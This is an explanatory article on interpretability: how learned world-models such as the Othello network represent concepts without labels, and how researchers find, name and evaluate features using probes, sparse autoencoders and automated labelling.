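# Labelling the concepts inside large learned world-models, and whether they can be translated into human terms

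## What is a learned world-model, and what would it mean to label it?

A world-model is the part of a system that represents how the world is and predicts what will happen in it. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out its options there first (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). Early AI programmers wrote such models by hand, so they knew what every part meant. A modern neural network acquires its model in training, as a by-product of learning to predict data, and nobody writes down what the parts stand for. Labelling the model means working that out afterwards, in words that people can use.

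Researchers use the term "world-model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to almost anything a system has learned about how its surroundings are built or how they change, so long as it helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) has a stricter definition, under which a world-model is an internal state that evolves as the outside world does and reflects what an agent's actions would bring about. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, usually use a weaker one. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a world-model in this sense as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever process produced the data. That weaker definition is enough here, since the representation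 is what needs labels.

### The Othello network

Roughly speaking, a network trained by prediction receives the start of a sequence, such as half a sentence, and assigns a probability to every possible next item. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, in the direction that would have made the true next item more probable. The procedure uses only the sequences, but the process that produced them often has a hidden state, and knowing that state makes the next item much easier to predict. A latent variable is a quantity included in a model to explain observations but not directly observed. If computing a latent variable lowers the prediction error, training tends to produce weights that compute it.

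The standard demonstration uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language-model-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the board, disc colours or rules. After training, its top guess for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorising whole games cannot explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible openings, about a quarter of all possible games.

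They then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers that take the network's internal numbers as input, to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer the probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, while similar probes on an untrained network got about a quarter wrong. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. So Li and colleagues altered the internal numbers until the probes' output showed one changed disc, then let the network continue. Its predictions mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

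The network also tracks squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explained this by splitting the training signal into three parts. The first comes from predicting the next move. The second comes from predicting later moves, which uses what the network computed at earlier ones, so tracking a disc that is irrelevant now can help ten moves later. The third arises because the network uses the same weights at every move, so a computation that helps at one point in the game runs at every point. For squares that did not affect the next move, the signal from the next prediction was indistinguishable from zero. The later predictions and the shared weights still built a representation of those squares, but a weaker one.

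*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reproduced this finding in seven language models, with similar board features in all of them. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on a mix of ordinary Othello and a version in which they had scrambled the names of the squares. The network's internal codes for the two boards looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a rotation to align them, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random codes given the same treatment. The network had represented the same board structure twice, in two arbitrary orientations. The codes are "unlabelled" in the sense that you can't tell from the numbers alone which square they stand for.

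Researchers disagree about how coherent such a model is. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a test. A simple function should recover the state of the world from the network's internals, an equally simple one should not recover it from the raw input or the output, and edits to the internal state should change behaviour in the predicted way. The Othello network does fairly well on this test, but the paper also notes that it relies on brittle rules of thumb. Quanta Magazine goes further and describes today's language models as "bags of heuristics", citing one that gave near-perfect directions around Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets. The dispute matters less for labelling than it might seem, because neither a coherent model nor a collection of local rules comes with names for its parts.

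### Activations, features, concepts, ontologies

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. In the Othello network, the list has 512 entries. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. (Moving along a direction means changing all the entries together in fixed proportions.) This definition is loose, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include "cat plus car" and seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which leaves out anything a protein-folding network might learn that chemists don't yet understand. They chose the third, which counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron (a single entry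 in the activation), and admitted that it is slightly circular.

A concept is a way of grouping or describing things, which a person or machine uses to predict and reason. A label is a word or short description that a person or program attaches to a feature. An ontology is the whole set of concepts that a person or machine uses to describe the world.

Two players can agree on every move of a game while using concepts that have little in common. Suppose they take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a square with rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, the game becomes noughts and crosses, because the winning triples are exactly the square's lines. One player can therefore think in sums and the other in lines. Some of their concepts translate easily, such as "even number" to "corner". But if the target changes to 16, the player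 who thinks in sums barely has to adjust, while the player who thinks in lines sees eight winning triples with no common shape. We could explain the new rule to that player only by listing all eight triples or by teaching them arithmetic.

### More features than neurons

Labelling each neuron in a language model with a word mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

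A layer with two neurons can represent two features by giving each its own neuron. It can represent three if their directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is then the sum of the directions of whichever features are present, each multiplied by its strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the same general formula. The reading for each feature is how far the activation points along that feature's direction, with negative values treated as zero.

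| Features present, at strength 1 | Activation | Raw readings for A, B, C | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, but two active together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. This unwanted mixing is called interference, and it does little harm when features are rare. If each of the three is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about three inputs out of ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time,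 it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions rises exponentially with the number of dimensions, so spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features.

The first neuron in the table's example reads 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so no single word fits it. The things to label are directions, and someone has to find them first. (A mixed-up neuron is no proof of superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that perfectly separate directions look just as mixed if they happen to sit at an angle to the neurons.)

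### Finding, naming, translating

Labelling involves three tasks that people often conflate. Finding means identifying the activation patterns that work as units. Naming means attaching labels to them. Translation means using one party's concepts to state what another party's concept refers to, closely enough to predict how the other party will use it.

Sometimes a learned concept is easy to label. Li and colleagues describe a network from 2017 that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its builders found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, so they could easily name it "sentiment". The network wrote negative reviews when they held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one, as the name would lead one to expect.

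Researchers had, in a practical sense, found the board inside the Othello network before they had the right labels for it. By 2022 they could read the board and edit it. But they labelled the squares black, white or empty, and with those labels the simplest probes, which look for one direction per label, reached only around 75% accuracy. This suggested that the network stored the board in a more complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the labels mine, yours and empty instead, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The same kind of probe then passed 99%, and adding a single direction to the activations was enough to change a disc. Knowing whose disc it is helps more with predicting legal moves than knowing its colour, which is the natural category for a spectator.

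A label can fit the information inside a network and still mislead people about how the network uses it. Someone who labels part of this network "the board position" will expect it to treat two different positions as different. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested that expectation in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by retraining five kinds of network, all good at predicting legal Othello moves, on small new tasks that depended on the board. The networks tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. A network retrained to output the board itself often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. A better translation would be something like "enough of the board to determine which moves are legal". "The board position" is only partly a mistranslation, though, because Rofin and colleagues could still read the less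 relevant squares at better than chance.

Researchers call a description faithful if it matches what the model computes, rather than merely sounding right or correlating with it. Tests of naming can fail to detect the difference. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a sparse autoencoder, the most common automatic tool for finding features, scored close to a fully trained version on several of the usual evaluations, even though its directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

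### Two overlapping circles

AI safety researchers first called this problem ontology identification. The task is to find the things that a human goal or question refers to within a system that may divide up the world differently than people do. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, calls the object of this search a "giant unlabeled world-model". Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures the general situation as two overlapping circles, one containing the concepts people have and the other the concepts the machine uses.

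The concept of an empty Othello square belongs in the overlap, but other concepts can be on the human side alone. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then retrained it to predict gravitational force. The laws that fitted its predicted forces made no physical sense, and they differed between samples of solar systems. As far as anyone could tell from that test, the network had learned to predict orbits without Newton's concept of force.

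Machine-only concepts are those a model uses and people do not yet have. People gain new concepts as they learn, so a machine-only concept may later become a shared one. An alien concept would be a machine-only concept that no explanation could ever convey to people. Whether any exist is unsettled.

People who rely on a system want to check what it represents as true without having to trust its output. With the Othello network they can do this, at least roughly, by reading the internal board and comparing it with the real one. They also want to refer to things inside the model. An instruction to protect a particular patient has no effect until it is connected to whatever in the model represents that patient. A missing label makes both harder, and a wrong one may be worse, because the check would seem to pass and the instruction would attach to something else.

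## Why does a learned world-model come without labels?

In 2026 Steven Byrnes described a hypothetical unlabelled world-model with 10 million nodes and a billion links. A typical link is "NODE 1984357 implies NODE 9238572 with strength 0.16209". This link means roughly that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody inspecting the model knows that. A plan in this system is a list of a few thousand numbers, starting with, say, 6405951, 4505739 and 3901796. Byrnes asks how the people in charge could find out whether the plan will kill 200 million people.

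The model may well contain the answer, in the sense that following the right links would lead to a node for mass death, but people couldn't recognise that node. The example also makes the problem easier than it really is, because it supplies the nodes. In a real network with superposition, someone has to find the units before anyone can label them.

### Learning from scratch

Byrnes attributes the missing labels to how such a model forms. In his essay *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he says that a system learns from scratch if its output is useless at first and becomes useful only through learning during its own lifetime. A neural network that starts with random weights fits this definition, and a blank flash drive trivially fits it too. Such a system can have plenty of built-in structure, such as a learning algorithm, a wiring plan and different learning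 speeds in different places, and lacks only the learned content at the start.

He hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex and the cerebellum, while the brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth. Genes that made people want many descendants would tend to spread, but if he is right, no gene can specify which neurons will represent "descendants", because that depends on what each person learns (and some people never form the concept). A programmer who wants a future brain-like AI to cure Alzheimer's disease has the same problem, because when the programmer writes the code, nothing in the system represents "Alzheimer's disease" yet.

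The evidence for brains is suggestive. Some researchers think that the brainstem controls most of what newborns do, though Byrnes warns that experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. The cortex looks fairly similar throughout, even though its areas handle things as different as vision and planning, as one would expect if a single learning method were fed different data. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, or under a fifth of a bit per cell, so it can't list the connections one by one. A short genetic rule could still produce them, so better evidence is that genetically identical fruit flies differ in their wiring in a comparable part of the brain. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from years of finding good explanations under this assumption, which is hard for anyone else to check.

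Many people disagree with the hypothesis. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that evolution built specialised modules into the mind, and Byrnes expects Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as probabilistic programs to agree with them. Other researchers describe evolution as a kind of pretraining, which would mean that the cortex starts with useful content. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly on his own side, and Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents his division of the brain into learning and steering parts favourably. Byrnes says he can't tell how mainstream the hypothesis is, because few neuroscientists discuss the question in these terms.

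Engineers normally start today's artificial networks with random weights, so there is little to dispute in their case. If Pinker's side is right about brains, that would mainly show that a mind can start with some of its concepts in fixed places, and so that engineers might be able to build one that way.

### The training score covers only predictions

Random starting weights explain why there are no labels at the beginning. Training could in principle add some, but the usual kind doesn't. A network that predicts the next word gets a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the penalty is 1.39, and at 0.5 it falls to 0.69. Nothing else goes into the formula. (Engineers often add a small penalty for large weights, but that concerns their size and not what they stand for.)

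Two networks that assign the same probabilities to every text get the same prediction score, even if one has a single unit for tyres and the other represents tyres across thousands of units. Training may well produce a unit for tyres, much as it produced a representation of the board in the Othello network, but it never records that the unit represents tyres.

### Many networks, one function

There are always many networks that make identical predictions. Take a small one with three hidden units, which are the neurons between input and output. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight *w* and applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output adds up the results, each with a weight *v*:

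output = v₁·tanh(w₁x) + v₂·tanh(w₂x) + v₃·tanh(w₃x)

Swapping two units along with their weights only changes the order of the sum, so the three units have 3! = 6 equivalent orders. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of both of a unit's weights also leaves the output unchanged, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations of signs. Together, these give 6 × 8 = 48 networks with different internals and exactly the same behaviour.

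For *n* units, there are n! × 2ⁿ such versions. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives the figure as 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ for a single layer of 128 units. The usual random starting weights make all these versions equally likely, so chance determines which one training produces. Neither "unit 2" nor a positive value of unit 2 therefore has a fixed meaning.

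Layers without a function like tanh between them have even more freedom. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of two such layers, then for any invertible matrix R

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)

because R⁻¹ and R cancel. Suppose that a network computes the price of some fruit, at 3 per apple and 1 per pear. One version has a unit for apples and a unit for pears, and outputs 3 × apples + 1 × pears. Another has a unit for the total number of pieces and a unit for the surplus of apples over pears, and outputs 2 × total + 1 × surplus. With four apples and two pears, the units read 4 and 2 in the first version and 6 and 2 in the second, and both output 14. The second unit reads 2 in both cases, but in one network it means two pears and in the other it means two more apples than pears.

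*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these equivalences, which mathematicians call symmetries. It reports that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same weights apart from the order and signs of their units. So a network's behaviour can determine much of its internal structure without labelling any of it. Networks that use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, can have further hidden equivalences.

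Real language models break many of these symmetries. Most are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Before a layer reads the list, a normalisation step rescales it and multiplies each entry by its own learned factor. Rotating the list would mix its entries and apply the wrong factors to them, so arbitrary rotations no longer leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) identifies the symmetries that remain. LayerNorm, an older normalisation method, also subtracts the average of the entries. Flipping one sign would change that average, so only reorderings and a flip of all the signs at once remain. RMSNorm, which many recent open models use, skips the subtraction, so each sign can also flip separately.

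| Part of a network | Changes that leave the output the same | Equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh layer, n units | Reordering units, flipping signs | n! × 2ⁿ |
| ReLU layer, n units | Reordering units, rescaling each by a positive factor | Infinitely many |
| Two linear layers in a row | Any invertible mixing | Infinitely many |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, d entries | Reordering entries, flipping all signs together | 2 × d! |
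| Residual stream with RMSNorm, d entries | Reordering entries, flipping any signs | 2ᵈ × d! |

Some continuous freedom remains inside attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that the numbers a head passes along can be rotated in any way, because the next matrix can undo the rotation exactly. The numbers that determine which words a head attends to have much less freedom in models with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats continuous symmetry as exact only in linear parts such as these, and as approximate or reduced in a whole network.

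Sweeney tested the result for the residual stream on seven models. An allowed relabelling of the entries changed the raw output scores by about 0.0001 at most, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which is not an allowed relabelling because the model uses LayerNorm, changed them by more than 100. In a further test, an allowed relabelling preserved the effects of several edits to a model's behaviour, but the new list of the ten most important entries had none in common with the old one.

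The symmetries are partly broken, which helps with labelling. If only reorderings and sign flips remain, the individual entries are at least definite things that one could try to name. Names can also carry over between models that descend from the same base model, where 96% to 100% of entries kept their place. But Sweeney could reliably match only 0.5% to 3.1% of entries between separately trained generations of a model family, so anyone who labels by position has to relabel almost everything after each new training run.

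### What the data leave open

Ignoring the network's arbitrary choices and looking for the true factors behind the data doesn't always solve this problem, because those factors often aren't identifiable. Statisticians call a factor identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to single it out.

Suppose a program draws circles using two settings, hue and size, which it picks independently from the same standard bell curve. Define p = (hue + size)/√2 and q = (hue − size)/√2, which are also independent and follow the same curve. A second program could pick p and q, convert them back into hue and size, and draw the same pictures equally often, so you couldn't tell from any number of pictures which program drew them. Yet changing p alone changes both the hue and the size of the circle.

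Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond bell curves. Any set of two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution (one that has a density) can be replaced by infinitely many other sets that produce the same data, with each new factor mixing all the old ones. No method can distinguish these sets from the data alone. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to separate factors. Random starting values and tuning affected the results more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to pick out the successful models without already knowing the true factors.

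The theorem covers only methods that make no further assumptions about the model and the data, so the task is not hopeless. Later theorems add assumptions. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) assumes that each observation comes with a class, such as "shark" or "turtle", and that the classes differ enough in their concepts. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which only one class has that concept and every other concept appears in at least one of the remaining classes. Sharks and turtles alone cannot separate "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither. Adding a sleek fish that eats only algae would isolate "predator". The method fails for dog breeds if the only concepts available are shared by all the breeds, such as "barks" and "furry".

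When the conditions hold and there are enough data, each recovered variable corresponds to one true concept, but the order and scale of the variables are unknown. Sleeve length might be variable 7, with higher values meaning shorter sleeves. Even if the method recovers every concept, someone still has to name them. In a test on pictures of clothes, the method found variables that changed the sleeves, torso or shoulders of a pullover, and Zheng and colleagues could name them because they could look at the pictures.

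Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), settle for recovering concepts that people have chosen in advance, rather than every factor. For each concept, somebody filters a data set, for instance by keeping only the images of dark red objects. If the concepts correspond to directions in the hidden space, and the data sets are varied enough, then *n* concepts require only *n* + 2 data sets. Ten concepts would need twelve, even if thousands of factors lie behind the images. The concepts have names only because people supplied them along with the filters. Any concept that nobody filtered for stays unnamed, which would include any concept that only the machine has.

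### Words at the edges of a language model

Language models are a partial exception, because their inputs and outputs are words. The last layer holds a list of numbers, or vector, for each word or piece of a word in the vocabulary. To score "Paris" as the next word, the model multiplies the final activation entry by entry with the vector for "Paris" and adds up the results. Pushing the activation along that vector raises the score for "Paris", so that direction comes with a label. The label survives a change of axes, provided that the word vectors change too. Each input word also has its own vector.

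Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, asked how much this reveals about the concepts behind the text. They assumed that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the text so far and the next word, and that the text almost determines what those concepts are. With some further conditions on the vocabulary, they showed that the final activation is approximately

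A × (log-probabilities of the possible combinations of concepts) + a constant

This means that predicting words is enough to make a network represent concepts, and in a fairly simple form. But A is an unknown matrix that mixes the concepts together. It depends on how probable each combination of concepts is given each word, and calculating those probabilities would require already knowing the concepts, so having labelled words is not enough to separate them.

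The labels also cover only the network's inputs and outputs. In between, a model may represent that a speaker is being sarcastic, or that a bracket is still open, without favouring any particular word. Even for inputs and outputs, a word is a rough label, since "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that holds money. The Othello network was also partly labelled, because each possible output was a named square, but those names didn't show that it represented discs as "mine" and "yours".

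Some of Byrnes's 10 million nodes would presumably also connect to something already labelled, such as a camera, a motor or the sound of the word "tyre", and an investigator could start there and work inwards. The example is therefore less discouraging than it looks, though experiments would have to show how far an investigator could get this way.

### Supplying labels from the start

If training doesn't produce labels, people could put them in beforehand. The purest attempt is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand in formal logic. All of its terms have readable names. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 350 person-years. By 2017 it had taken well over a thousand, and the knowledge base held about 24.5 million rules and assertions. Lenat hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. It never reached that point,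 although it found some commercial uses.

Everything in Cyc's knowledge base has a name, but the knowledge base leaves out whatever its writers could not put into rules, such as how to recognise a face. The names are there to help people. If someone replaced every term in Cyc with a number, its reasoning program would draw the same conclusions, and a rule about tyres would look much like Byrnes's link between two nodes.

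A less laborious approach is to let a network learn but reserve named slots inside it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for identifying 200 species of bird that first predicted 112 named properties, such as wing colour, and then chose the species from those predictions alone. A similar network graded arthritis in knee X-rays by first predicting ten clinical signs, including bone spurs, and did as well as an ordinary network. The bird network had an error rate of about 20%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, and this rose to about 24% when the researchers trained the two stages separately. The benefit of the named slots was that a doctor could correct a wrongly predicted sign and see the final grade change.

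Building in labels requires people to mark the named properties in the training data. Most of the network still stays unlabelled, because the layers that turn pixels into "bone spurs" come before the slots. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the slots can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. A slot called "wing colour" might hold a value of 0.83 instead of 0.81 because of something about the beak, and the second stage can learn to use the difference. Built-in labels therefore need checking, much like labels attached afterwards.

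Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, wants to avoid both writing a world-model by hand and annotating a learned one. In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposes building a process that outputs a complete world-model in a readable symbolic form, separate from any agent that might act on it. The process would search for the shortest description of a huge and varied data set, measuring length in a language that people can already read, such as Python. A short description avoids repetition, so it should define a common pattern once and then reuse it. A neural network would be a poor candidate because each of its weights would add to the length. If some unfamiliar language suited the world better than Python, the description would first have to define that language, and Ruthenis expects the definition to be built up in small steps that people could follow.

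This relies on the world having a structure that breaks down into simple steps. Work on "natural latents" tries to make this kind of claim precise. Ruthenis's main evidence is that people already understand the world in such steps. They understand a body through its organs and the organs through their cells, holding only a few things in mind at each step. Byrnes's counterexample is a charismatic salesperson, whose thousands of learned tricks are hard for anyone to describe, including the salesperson. Ruthenis concedes that parts of human world-models may be accessible only to intuition, but doesn't expect that to be a problem for the finished product.

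Finding the description is a further problem. No general procedure can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so the plan needs a good approximation that runs in reasonable time. In 2025 Ruthenis considered the theory well developed for one of the three parts of the problem, learning an abstraction from many examples of it. Recognising a familiar abstraction in a new form had not yet been formally defined, and work on sorting raw data into suitable examples had barely begun. Ruthenis estimated that the work would take three to five years if things went well and under a decade otherwise, with $40,000 enough to pay for one year of Ruthenis's own work. AI systems with superhuman mathematical ability could cut years of this to almost nothing, Ruthenis added, but only once somebody had stated the problem formally. *Research Agenda* reports no working system, so its approach can't yet be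 compared on performance with Koh's networks or Cyc.

Even if the plan worked, most of the names would still be missing. Descriptive variable names make a program longer, so the shortest program would leave them out, and the variable for a tyre might well be "x41". Ruthenis compares reading the result to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. People could at least trace each definition back to terms they know and work out what x41 is, which is much more than they could do with Byrnes's node numbers.

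## How are labels attached after training, and how good are they?

Most networks have no named slots or readable code after training, so researchers attach labels afterwards. They search the activations for features, collect passages on which each feature is active, ask a language model what those passages have in common, and test whether its answer predicts the feature's activity on new text. This produces a plausible label for nearly every feature, but checking whether the label is right takes much more work.

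### From activations to labels

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a list z with one strength for every feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂:

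z = f(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E, D, a and b are learned weights, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and f is a function such as ReLU. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, averaged over many activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give its standard form:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. Suppose λ is 0.1. A reconstruction that uses two features, at strengths 3 and 4, and has a squared error of 1 gets a loss of 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.7. One that uses twenty features at strength 1 and has a squared error of only 0.2 gets 0.2 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.2, so training favours the first. (Many recent SAEs, called TopK, have no penalty and simply keep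 the k largest strengths.)

The dictionary has many more features than the activation has entries. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for a model whose activations have 2,304 entries. The training loss doesn't refer to words, so each feature is identified by a number instead of a name.

A language model then writes the labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows a procedure in which the model receives ten random phrases on which a feature is active and ten on which it isn't, and writes a label for whatever sets the first ten apart. The researchers had labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features in one SAE.

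To score a label, researchers give it to another language model, or to a second copy of the one that wrote it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three common tests. In simulation, the scoring model predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the feature is active on the tokens marked in a passage.

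### A label that scores well and is wrong

Suppose that feature 4417 is active while a quotation mark is open, and makes the network more likely to close the quotation. Researchers use news articles to label the feature. Most people quoted in the news are officials or experts, so the labelling model generates the label "statements by officials". In a detection test with 50 passages on which the feature is active and 50 random ones, the scoring model might use this label to classify 96 correctly, because few random passages contain either a quotation or an official.

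The table below gives made-up activations for each token, including quotation marks, and the predictions someone might make from the label.

| Text | Real activations | Predicted from the label | Correlation over all text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister said “taxes will fall” | 0, 0, 0, 5, 6, 6, 7, 0 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 0.92 |
| The minister said taxes would fall | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7 | 0.52 |
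| They watched “Brief Encounter” | 0, 0, 5, 6, 7, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.18 |

The label scores 0.92 on sentences like those that suggested it. Adding one sentence that mentions an official without quotation marks and one that has a film title in quotation marks lowers its score to 0.18. Random sampling rarely produces such cases, and someone has to suspect the error before they can look for it.

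Passages that activate a feature usually share several properties, and the labelling model cannot tell which of them the feature represents. If officials and quotation marks nearly always occur together in the sample, a label for either fits about equally well. Switching the feature off would show which label is right. If the feature tracks quotation marks, the network would start to leave quotations open but would be no worse at writing about officials. Anyone who used the "officials" label to monitor what the network represents about officials would then miss everything it represents about them outside quotation marks.

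### How much does a high score prove?

Automated labelling of this kind began in 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL and introduced simulation as the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, re-examined 400 of those neurons and found an average correlation of 0.160 between GPT-4's predictions and the real activations. The stored test sets listed the five passages with the strongest activity first, and a rule that predicted 1 throughout those five and 0 everywhere else scored 0.227. GPT-4 hadn't received the passages in that order, so it couldn't have used that rule. Superposition probably explains part of GPT-4's low score, since each label described a single neuron.

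SAE features get much higher scores, but Chen found a shortcut there too. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, stores the results of fuzzing tests. In its tests of 500 GPT-2 features, the inactive passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 in the active ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in each inactive passage, reached an accuracy of 0.969 without using the labels. Language models that used the labels averaged 0.838.

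This doesn't mean that the language models were relying on the counting rule. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, while the score of the one original scorer that Chen could rerun barely moved. Labels also helped a commercial prediction model called Jev on fresh passages without these cues, where it reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen's results are a reason to distrust the absolute scores, but they don't show that any published ranking of features was wrong. Chen recommends publishing each absolute score next to the best score that a rule can get without reading the label.

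A label can also be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and in many settings the labels scored about as well as those from trained models. A random network still passes on which word it received, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" in it, and the label "Tuesday" will be correct. But features in the trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few words.

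Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. They set its directions at random and kept each one close to its starting direction during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE held near its random start |
|---|---|---|
| Label quality | 0.90 | 0.87 |
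| Finding a known concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |

These results are less damning than they look, because the directions could still move. A similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, enough to give a direction of length 1 a learned component of 0.6. When the directions were completely fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs themselves. But if scores on a test are nearly the same in the two columns, a good score is weak evidence that anyone has found the network's own concepts.

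### What people find when they check

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) diagnosed all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Each feature came with 20 passages, three labels from different language models and nine scores. Three interpretability researchers judged roughly 100 features each by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

By this count, 45% to 51% of the features had good labels. Another 43% to 46% were noisy, meaning that their passages had no coherent pattern to describe. The labelling model missed a real pattern much less often. Most of the failures therefore came from the SAE, so better prompts would not help much. The totals are rough, since the classifier agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the researchers had labelled with help from a language model, but all three experts reached the same conclusion about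 the main source of failure.

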